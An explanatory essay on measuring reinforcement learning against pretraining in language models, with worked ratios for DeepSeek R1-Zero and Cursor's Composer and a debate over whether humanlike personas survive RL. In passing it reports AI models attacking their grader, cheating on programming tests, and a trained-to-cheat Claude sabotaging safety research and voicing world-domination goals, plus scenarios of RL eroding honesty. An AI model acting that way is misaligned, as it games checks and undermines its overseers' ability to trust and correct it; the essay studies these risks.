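# Measures for comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining in language models

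## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the argument from their ratio

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of mostly human writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

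RL's share of training changes by orders of magnitude depending on whether one counts arithmetic operations, answers generated, updates to the network or information taken in. This is a problem for the common argument that if RL makes up only a tiny part of training compared with pretraining, the finished model should still behave much like the human writing it started from.

### What each stage does to the model

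A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights are the numbers inside its network that determine these probabilities, and training adjusts them.

Pretraining needs only text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that came next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 1 bit if the probability was one half, about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. An optimizer calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that average, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

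RL usually has no reference answer for the model to copy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book-length introduction to the subject, concentrates on policy-gradient methods, which made RL popular for language models. (The "policy" is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt.) In the variant that developers often use for reasoning tasks, one round goes like this:

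1. The algorithm picks a prompt, say a mathematics problem.
2. The current model writes several complete answers to it. Each answer is a rollout, and together they form a group.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The scorer may be a program that checks the final answer, in which case people speak of RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), or a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, as in RL from human feedback (RLHF).
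4. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which is how much better that rollout scored than the average of its group.
5. It finds the change in the weights that would make each rollout likelier, multiplies that change by the rollout's advantage, and applies the sum.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, computes each rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts solve the problem, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one rollout succeeded, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. Some variants leave out the division because it gives extra weight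 to problems that almost every rollout passes or almost every rollout fails. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem, although generating the answers took just as much computation.

The two losses are closely related. Here T is the number of tokens in a text, G is the number of rollouts in a group, and Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i.

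| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ ∣ earlier tokens) | −(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢₜ ∣ prompt, earlier tokens) |
| Source of the text | Mostly people | The model itself |
| Weight on each token | Always the same | Aᵢ, which can be positive, negative or zero |

Working versions of the RL loss above add refinements, such as a limit on how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. Without them, and with every advantage set to 1, the loss would be next-token prediction on the model's own output. Only the advantage carries information about success or failure, and in group-relative methods, as Lambert points out, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A pointless detour in a successful answer therefore gets the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

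Two other stages usually come between pretraining and RL, and both use the pretraining loss. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the example of training on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, in a separate phase after the main corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on a smaller set of example answers. According to a PyTorch primer, a crucial difference from pretraining is that in SFT the model sees the prompt but does not learn to predict it. SFT and RL together are usually called "post-training".

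Any ratio depends on how we classify these middle stages, which is harder than it looks. Suppose company A trains a model by RL, the model's written reasoning ends up on the internet, and company B fine-tunes its own model on that reasoning. Company B has done no RL if we classify training by the form of the loss. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, would count it as RL because RL produced the patterns that company B's model copies. That seems right if the question is where a model's character comes from.

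### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, such as multiplying 347 by 28. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave a certain way across situations, such as cheating on programming tasks when tampering with the tests would be easier than fixing the code. Two models can be equally good at programming even if only one of them tends to cheat.

Both RLVR and RLHF can change a model's capabilities and its dispositions, but developers use them for different ends. They use RLVR mostly to build skill and RLHF mostly to make a model pleasant and well behaved. Byrnes reports the conventional view that RLHF also reduces skill slightly. The difference matters here because the argument from the ratio is about dispositions, while much of the evidence that people bring to it concerns capabilities. For instance, Byrnes's main claim is about the source of models' abilities,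 and he treats alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals its makers intend, as one of three debates that the claim bears on.

### The argument and its reverse

The optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model a broadly humanlike character.
2. RL is small beside pretraining.
3. Further training that is small beside what came before leaves most of the earlier character in place.
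4. So the humanlike character mostly survives RL.

Marks and colleagues have worked out the first step in most detail. To predict a story about two rivals for the same job, a model must represent what each of them wants and believes, so over the whole corpus it learns to simulate a huge number of characters, or personas. According to their "persona selection model", post-training picks out and refines one of these, "the Assistant", and chatbot users mostly interact with that character. Some of their evidence comes from Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the model is being. They found the same direction in the model before post-training, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

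Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* extends the first step from character to values. It argues that because human writing is full of promises, excuses, accusations and judgments, a model that predicts it well absorbs norms along with grammar, and post-training selects among the norms already there. The essay acknowledges that models absorb the bad parts too, since they "inherit all of us". In testing, Anthropic's Mythos model attacked the program that was grading it, which the essay interprets as the kind of corner-cutting a human professional does under pressure. That interpretation may be correct, but it also means that being humanlike is little assurance of good behaviour, because a model could keep its human character through any amount of RL and still cheat.

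The second step of the argument predates chatbots. In 2016 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, compared machine intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. Lambert repeats the image in *Lecture 5*, a companion to the book, and adds that with agents, RL may now use more compute than the cherry implies. Byrnes instead compares RL to an elephant in the room and learning by imitation to Mount Everest.

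The reverse argument starts from the same place.

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model a broadly humanlike character.
2. That character lasts only while RL stays small beside pretraining.
3. Developers keep enlarging RL, which will come to rival or exceed pretraining.
4. So the humanlike character will fade.

The same people often hold both views, one about the present and one about the future. Marks and colleagues expect the persona account to describe a model more completely the less the model learns during RL. They also expect much larger post-training to make models less like their pretrained base. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short version of their post, raises the worry that models with longer and more intensive post-training will be "less persona-like". Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, but Marks and colleagues have the impression, which they describe as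 intuitive, that the persona account predicted behaviour as well at the end of the year as before.

In a comment on their post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, made the reverse argument in terms of compute. In the scenario, training for agency starts to have a significant effect as it comes to use far more compute than pretraining. Developers first give the model an identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then changes that identity, for example by shifting the meaning of "honest" so that honesty interferes with the tasks less often. Another participant asked whether the result would still be descended from the Assistant but no longer resemble any persona in the pretraining text, and Kokotajlo agreed.

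Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger argues that relatively small amounts of RL only elicit a persona the base model already had, and thought in late 2025 that this was still largely true of current models. Enough RL on tasks that require influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company, would instead be likely to create coherent agents with their own long-term goals. At the start of 2024, Hubinger had put the chance that this would prove catastrophic at 20 to 25%, the highest estimate for any of the three routes to misalignment Hubinger listed. On this view, the kind of task matters as well as the amount of training, and a ratio of RL to pretraining measures only the amount.

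Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts that the persona account is roughly true but still expects it to fail. The pretraining text contains no real superintelligence, so a model that becomes superintelligent through far more RLVR has to extrapolate, and Bostock doubts that repeated programming and mathematics problems would make a persona grow the way a person does. One reply to the post was that there need not be a sudden break, because whatever motives the developers have been strengthening all along would mostly persist. Byrnes thinks that niceness comes from imitation and that RL dilutes it, a view that goes back to *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), but calls the rate of dilution unclear.

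One can accept the optimistic argument that a small amount of RL leaves character alone without accepting the reverse, that a large amount destroys it. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* by Garriga-Alonso takes roughly this position. It argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, and that they have only become better at following their developers' intent as developers have applied more and more RL. Marks and colleagues offer a mechanism that would explain this. A network that can already simulate people can easily do well in post-training by adapting one of those simulations, and gradient learning tends to reuse what is there, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. On this view, persona-like behaviour could persist through a great deal of RL, provided that the tasks remain things a humanlike character might do.

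The argument from the ratio does reach a limit at some point. Marks and colleagues point to the game-playing networks of Silver and colleagues (2017), which started from random weights and reached superhuman play in chess and Go through RL alone. Nothing they learned came from people. A base model is at the opposite extreme, with no RL, and the dispute is about models between the two.

### Small in which quantity?

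Whether RL counts as a "small" part of training depends on the unit of measurement. Byrnes estimates that if RL took up half of the training compute, it might still have supplied only 0.01% of the information that the model took in. Measured by compute, such a model would already have reached the point at which trouble is expected in Kokotajlo's scenario. But if RL kept supplying information at the same rate per unit of compute, it would need roughly ten thousand times the compute of pretraining to supply as much information as pretraining did.

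The optimist needs a quantity in which RL is small, and the pessimist needs one in which it is catching up. Both can find one, but it is harder to find one that is relevant, because a quantity can be small and have nothing to do with character. One reader of Byrnes's post objected that pretraining stores many facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, that take up information but have no bearing on alignment. Goals and habits of reasoning might take up very little, and RL might be acting mainly on them. Byrnes replied that pretraining teaches goal-like patterns too. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and with tools attached, that sort of expectation can become action. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that pretraining contributes to dispositions, not how much it contributes relative to RL.

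Byrnes notes that RL's small share of training can also be a reason for concern. Models in 2026 already show some of the ruthless score-seeking that Byrnes associates with RL. If RL is a tiny part of training by some measure, then a tiny part was enough to produce visible problems, and a larger amount looks more worrying as a result.

Some people have tried to judge RL's influence from the models themselves instead of the ratio. They have looked at the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and drawn opposite conclusions. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a post from 2026, observes that strong RL can make this reasoning less readable and less faithful. It argues that the reasoning should stay human if RL only chose among human personas, so strong RL must be doing something else. Byrnes stresses that the reasoning of current models is still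 mostly readable, nothing like a string of random tokens, and infers that RL has not yet had much influence compared with imitation. The two claims are compatible, since one concerns what strong RL does and the other concerns current models. But a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a model's internal processing can change while its text stays readable, so readability cannot establish how much has changed. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* ends by asking where the transition from selecting a persona to something more alien occurs, and how anyone could measure it.

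### Three tests for a measure

A quantity that could carry either argument has to pass three tests.

1. Can one compute it for both stages, under the same definition? A ratio needs a numerator and a denominator in the same unit. Pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, is natural in RL, but most pretraining text sets no task that a model could pass or fail.

2. Does it stay the same when nothing about the model's behaviour changes? A group of eight rollouts that all succeed costs as much compute as any other group and, with every advantage at zero, leaves the model as it was. A developer could double some measures of RL by adding problems of this kind, without making the model any less human.

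3. Does it predict change in dispositions? This is the hardest of the three, and an experiment that Anthropic describes shows why. Researchers trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, and it began to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination. When they trained it on cheating again, but with prompts that explicitly asked for the cheating, the desire for world domination did not appear. The persona account explains the difference by what each episode implies about the Assistant: a character who cheats unasked is probably malicious, and one who cheats on request is following instructions. Yet the two runs could match in compute, in rollouts and in optimizer steps, and a measure that gives them the same reading has missed the change in character.

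## One training run measured in several units

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is convenient for this arithmetic because DeepSeek disclosed most of the numbers and applied RL directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Skipping supervised fine-tuning avoids most of the difficulty of classifying the stages between pretraining and RL. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a later model with a longer training recipe. RL raised R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

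The stages are still not perfectly separated. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have picked up some effects of OpenAI's post-training from the web. The calculations below count all of that text as pretraining.

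### The inputs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The network has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

For the RL stage, DeepSeek gives the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run lasted 10,400 steps, and each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question:

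10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 rollouts

A "step" here means one update of the weights. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, which the algorithm split into 16 batches of 512, making one update from each batch.

DeepSeek describes the run as 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the *Nature* supplement lists only 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning questions. This discrepancy does not affect the number of rollouts.

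### GPU-hours

DeepSeek reports that the RL run took 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, which matches its statement that 512 GPUs ran for about 198 hours. That is 3.8% of the 2.664 million GPU-hours used for the main pretraining run. DeepSeek then used another 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer texts, and adding those to the pretraining total lowers the ratio to 3.6%.

Other published ratios for the same work differ slightly because they use different hour counts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) rounds the RL run to 100,000 hours and gets 3.75%. Lambert gives about 5%, using the 147,000 hours that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero and R1 together.

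GPU-hours are the easiest of these quantities to look up, but they depend on how busy the chips were and don't show how many ran at once. Pretraining took about 55 days on 2,048 GPUs and the RL run took a little over 8 days on 512, so RL took 15% as long as pretraining.

### Tokens

The main missing figure is the average length of an answer. DeepSeek plots length over the course of training but does not state the mean. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (early 2025), Epoch AI estimated an average of about 4,000 tokens from the plot in the first version of the paper. That plot covers roughly 8,000 steps, and answers reach about 8,000 tokens by the end. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and answers became markedly longer.

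If answers averaged 4,000 tokens before that change and 8,000 after it, the mean for the whole run would be a little under 5,000. The table below uses 5,000, with a range of 4,000 to 10,000. The upper end is generous, since it would require answers in the last 2,200 steps to average more than 32,000 tokens.

5.32 million rollouts × 5,000 tokens ≈ 27 billion tokens

This is 0.18% of the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, with a range of 0.14% to 0.36%. The model could have generated at most 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining total, if every answer had run to the maximum length. The calculation excludes the questions, which were typically a few hundred tokens long at most.

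### FLOP

A forward pass, in which the network computes its predictions, takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active weight (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about 4 more. Pretraining therefore used:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

RL needs more arithmetic per token, because the model has to write the text before it can learn from it. The table assumes 12 FLOP per active weight per token:

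- 4 for writing the answer. The basic cost is 2, but Epoch AI estimates that V3's attention mechanism, which looks back over the earlier text, roughly doubles it at these lengths.
- 2 for running a reference model over the answer. DeepSeek used this older copy of the model to discourage sudden changes.
- 6 for the forward and backward passes of training.

With 27 billion tokens, this comes to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of pretraining. The low estimate, 0.2%, uses 4,000 tokens per answer and Epoch AI's figure of 8 FLOP, which leaves out the reference model and a second forward pass for training. The high estimate, 1.2%, uses 10,000 tokens per answer and 20 FLOP, since attention takes more compute as answers get longer.

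The RL run used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but perhaps 0.4% as many FLOP. GPUs do less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating text than when it is training on finished text. In an analysis of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI assumed that RL runs achieve 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. Applying the RL range to 101,000 H800 hours gives 0.5 to 2.2% of pretraining FLOP. This overlaps only with the upper part of the range from counting tokens, so either the answers averaged more than 5,000 tokens or the chips were idle more than Epoch AI assumes, but DeepSeek has not disclosed enough to tell which.

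Epoch AI's original estimate for this run was far higher, at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of pretraining. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many answers it generated per step, so Ege Erdil, who made the estimate, assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project. That gave 65,536 rollouts per step, but the true number was 512. Erdil called the number of rollouts the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. With the disclosed settings, the same formula gives about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining.

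The cost estimate was much closer. Erdil put this phase at around $1 million, and DeepSeek's figure, at the same rental price per GPU-hour, is $202,000. Erdil had assumed that the chips would be about as busy as in pretraining, which partly cancelled the other error. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had used the 20% figure as a starting point for estimating the compute behind OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model whose training OpenAI had not described in detail. Any compute ratio cited for a model with undisclosed settings could be wrong by a similar factor.

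### Optimizer steps

DeepSeek gives the batch sizes for pretraining but not the number of steps, so it has to be calculated. For most of the run, each batch held 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. The 14.33 trillion tokens processed at that size took about 228,000 steps. The first 469 billion tokens came in smaller batches that grew from 3,072 sequences, which adds about 13,000 steps if the growth was steady. Training on longer texts added 2,000 more, for a total of about 243,000.

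The 10,400 RL steps are 4.3% of that. Any other schedule for the early batches would leave the ratio between 3.9% and 4.4%. The ratio is much higher than the token ratio because an RL batch held only about 2.6 million tokens, roughly 1/25 as many as a pretraining batch.

Counting steps ignores the learning rate, a setting that scales how far each update moves the weights. DeepSeek used a rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for most of pretraining, then lowered it in stages to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. In RL the rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶. Summing the learning rates over all steps gives about 44 for pretraining and 0.031 for RL, so RL's total is 0.07% of pretraining's, compared with 4.3% by step count. This is only a rough guide to how far the weights moved, because successive updates can cancel out.

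### Bits of reward

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, because it has only two possible values. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this limit to R1-Zero and gets 5.3 million bits for the whole run. The strict ceiling is higher, because DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, so the total reward could take three values and carry up to 1.6 bits. But a model soon learns a simple format, and after that the second reward is nearly always the same and carries almost no information.

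Pretraining has no rewards, but the information it supplies can be estimated from the loss instead. DeepSeek reports that V3-Base has a loss of 0.548 bits per byte on the Pile, a standard collection of text. Assuming 4 bytes per token, that is about 2.2 bits per token, or 32 trillion bits over 14.8 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the RL run supplied at most one bit for every six million from pretraining. Assuming 3 or 5 bytes per token makes little difference.

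This count may overstate what the model learns in pretraining, because much of the information in the text is detail that the model never retains. If pretraining left just one bit in each of the 671 billion weights, the ratio would be about fifty times higher, at 0.0008%, but still far below every other ratio here.

These figures also allow a rough check on Byrnes's estimate that RL with half of the training compute might supply 0.01% of the information. If R1-Zero's RL had continued at the same rate of reward bits per FLOP until it had used as much compute as pretraining, it would have supplied about 0.004% of the information. The two numbers are close, given how uncertain the inputs are.

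### The ratios side by side

| Unit | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | about 243,000 | 10,400 | 4.3% (3.9–4.4%) |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1.2 × 10²² | 0.4% (0.2–1.2%) |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 27 billion | 0.18% (0.14–0.36%) |
| Steps × learning rate | about 44 | 0.031 | 0.07% |
| Bits | about 32 trillion | at most about 5.3 million | 0.000016% |

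The highest ratio in the table is more than 250,000 times the lowest, mostly because the ratios use different units. Including the missing answer lengths could change the token and FLOP ratios, but only by a factor of a few.

### Weight change and KL divergence

The table omits two other measures, how far RL moved the weights and the KL divergence between the models before and after RL, because they can't be calculated from a training report. Measuring the weight change requires subtracting one model's weights from the other's, and calculating the KL divergence requires generating text with one model and comparing the probabilities that both models assign to it. DeepSeek has released the weights of R1-Zero and V3-Base, so outsiders can do both.

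Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison for this pair in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that 86.0% of the weights were the same before and after RL, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so about 14%, or some 94 billion weights, had changed. Pretraining starts from random values and changes practically all of the weights, so RL changed about 14% as many weights as pretraining, a higher figure than any in the table. This count ignores how far each weight moved, and it depends on the tolerance. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical single update would be too small to register, so a weight generally had to move in the same direction several times before it counted as changed.

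DeepSeek did not publish a KL divergence between R1-Zero and V3-Base. The training loss included a KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty measured the distance from a recent copy of the model and not the total distance from V3-Base. DeepSeek explains in the *Nature* supplement that it replaced the reference because the model can "diverge significantly" from its starting point over thousands of steps.

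### Which ratio matters

An optimist about human character can cite 0.000016% from this run, while a pessimist can cite 4.3%. The pessimist can also point out that the run dates from around the start of 2025 and that developers now use far more RL.

The table does not show which of them has chosen the right unit, because its rows measure only what went into training, not how the model's behaviour changed. DeepSeek counted how often R1-Zero wrote "wait" while reasoning, usually a sign that it was about to reconsider part of its reasoning. The word was almost absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. A count of training steps would not show that this habit appeared mostly in the last quarter of the run.

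## Total training compute as the measure

People who discuss the relative size of RL usually mean its share of training compute, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). R1-Zero's RL used about 0.4% as many FLOP as its pretraining. Some later models have used far more RL compute relative to pretraining, and for at least one of them, the training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining did. If compute is the right measure, it is doubtful that RL is small compared with pretraining in those models.

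### The case for FLOP

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it processes a web page or its own answer to a mathematics problem, so one can count the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in pretraining and in RL and take the ratio. Unlike a token count, a FLOP count includes the extra forward passes that RL needs to generate answers.

A FLOP total also depends little on how training is divided into batches. If DeepSeek had split each set of answers into 32 batches instead of 16, R1-Zero's share of optimizer steps would have doubled from 4.3% to 8.6%, but its FLOP total would have barely changed. Outsiders can check a claimed FLOP total against the number of chips, how long they ran and what they cost.

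Compute also shows where a developer put its effort. Chips are expensive, so a company that uses most of them for RL presumably expects RL to make a large difference. Effort has shifted toward post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the resources that complete post-training now requires with the state of pretraining at the beginning of 2023, when pretraining was moving out of reach for most researchers.

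Total compute at least goes up when a developer does more RL, whereas pretraining loss, the main alternative among the figures that developers publish, does not reflect RL at all. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released Anthropic's loss figures in response to a similar release by OpenAI, notes that the loss does not depend on the RL stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an internal Anthropic capability index that combines many tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored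 130, 133 and 140 on the same index with nearly identical losses.

But RL may not have a large influence on a model even if it uses a lot of compute. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, RL could take up most of the compute and still mainly draw on what pretraining supplied. Pachocki's claim is about intelligence, though, and a method that only harnesses a model's abilities could still change what the model tends to do with them.

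### What developers have disclosed

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described labs' spending on RL as generally small, especially relative to pretraining. The following month, xAI announced Grok 4 and said its RL ran "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That phrase could mean that RL used as many FLOP as pretraining, as many GPU-hours, or just the same cluster. If it meant equal GPU-hours, Epoch AI's ranges for chip utilization in each stage would put RL at 14% to 133% of pretraining FLOP.

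In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget for its V3.2 model exceeded 10% of the pretraining budget. For R1-Zero, RL had used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the V3.2 figure includes SFT as well as RL.

The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent and trains its own models, called Composer, for that agent. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. The digital agency Digital Applied reports that Composer 1.5's post-training took more compute than the pretraining of its base model. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, then RL compute rose from at least about 5% of pretraining compute for Composer 1 to more than 100% for Composer 1.5.

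Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for Kimi K2.5. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, but has not said how that compute is split.

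Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but it did not say how that compute was split between pretraining and RL. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a later clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and RL. RL for those models therefore used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but almost any ratio of RL to pretraining compute is possible.

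The same disclosure shows how far off outside estimates can be. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov concluded that several of these models were probably below 10²⁶, while the larger Mythos and Fable models could still be above it. Part of the difficulty is that estimates depend on numerical precision, and Nesov had assumed 8-bit arithmetic but now thinks 16-bit is more likely. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast, so the same number of GPU-hours can yield very different FLOP counts.

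### Where to draw the line around RL

Cursor's wording doesn't support reading its 85% as RL's share, because "additional training" covers something else. If the 85% were all RL, RL would be 5.7 times as large as pretraining.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the recipe for the previous model. Cursor first continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset that was mostly code. It spent most of the compute for this stage on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of up to 256,000, and finished with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. RL began only after that. Moonshot similarly described Cursor's contribution as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*,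 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The main text of the Composer 2 report does not give the compute used for each stage, so RL's share of the 85% is unknown. The table shows the ratio under different assumptions. "Mid-training" here means the continued pretraining plus the short round of SFT, and the 15% for Kimi K2.5 counts as pretraining.

| Mid-training's share of Cursor's own compute | RL's share of all compute | RL ÷ pretraining, counting mid-training as pretraining | RL ÷ pretraining, leaving mid-training out |
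|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 64% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 43% | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 21% | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Counting mid-training as part of RL gives 5.7 in every row, so the published figure is compatible with ratios from 0.09 to 5.7, a factor of about 60. RL used more compute than all next-token training combined only if mid-training took less than about 41% of Cursor's share. Moonshot's phrase "high-compute RL", from a congratulatory post, is weak evidence for one of the upper rows.

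Mid-training could reasonably be counted as pretraining, because it uses the pretraining loss, or as RL, because Cursor ran it to provide a better starting point for RL. To test whether it helps RL, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of mid-training, then put each through the same small round of SFT and identical RL. The copies that had reached a lower loss on Cursor's own code earned more reward after the same number of RL steps.

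For the argument about human character, the most important question is who wrote the mid-training text. If people wrote most of the code, mid-training is further imitation of people, but of a narrow kind, because code contains few of the promises, excuses and rivalries from which a base model learns about human character. If other AI models wrote much of it, mid-training may have passed on habits those models picked up in RL. Cursor has not disclosed the data, so the safest course is to give mid-training its own column rather than count it as pretraining or RL.

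The 15% includes Moonshot's own post-training as well as pretraining, and that post-training presumably included RL. Kimi K2.5 could already work as a coding agent before Cursor trained it. When Cursor ran it in its own system, it solved 65.1% of the problems on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 73.7% for Composer 2. Counting Moonshot's post-training as RL would raise RL's share slightly or substantially, depending on how much compute it used.

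Even inside Cursor's RL stage, some of the training does not fit the usual definition. An agent's rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end says little about which of its many actions was a mistake. Cursor therefore added a method for correcting individual mistakes in Composer 2.5:

1. It finds a point in the rollout where the model did something wrong, such as calling a tool that does not exist.
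2. It inserts a short hint at that point, for example a list of the tools that are available.
3. It computes the model's token probabilities with the hint in view. These become the target.
4. It trains the model, without the hint, to move its own probabilities towards the target.

Cursor calls this "targeted RL", and the model does learn from its own output, but none of those four steps uses a reward. The loss is a KL divergence between two versions of the same model's predictions, which makes the method closer to imitation. Cursor used it to change coding style and how the model communicates. This compute could be counted as RL or not, yet it may have changed the model's style more than a much larger amount of ordinary RL on programming problems did.

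Measuring total compute also requires deciding whether to count compute used outside the model's own training. Composer 2's RL used ordinary processors in four regions to run the software environments in which the agent worked, and a FLOP count for the network omits this. Developers also run many experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that most of their research compute went to work other than the final runs. A ratio meant to bear on character should exclude those experiments, because computation that never changed the released weights can have influenced the model only through its developers' choices.

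All this weakens the claim that FLOP are hard to redefine, since that is true of the total but not of the division between stages. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same problem in a policy setting in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so they need a definition that companies can't escape by reframing their activities. They point out that counting all of a company's work would meet that requirement but would also restrict safety research. Counting everything isn't an option for a ratio of RL to pretraining, which requires separate figures for the two stages.

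### Equal compute, different models

If DeepSeek had repeated the R1-Zero run with the learning rate set to zero, the run would have used about as many FLOP as the original. But every change to the weights would have been multiplied by zero, so the final model would have been identical to V3-Base.

Part of any real RL run uses compute but teaches the model almost nothing, because problems that the model always solves leave it unchanged. During RL, Cursor's Composer 2.5 began to get most of its training problems right, so Cursor selected and created harder problems as the run went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Without the harder problems, the compute would have kept rising while the model learned less and less.

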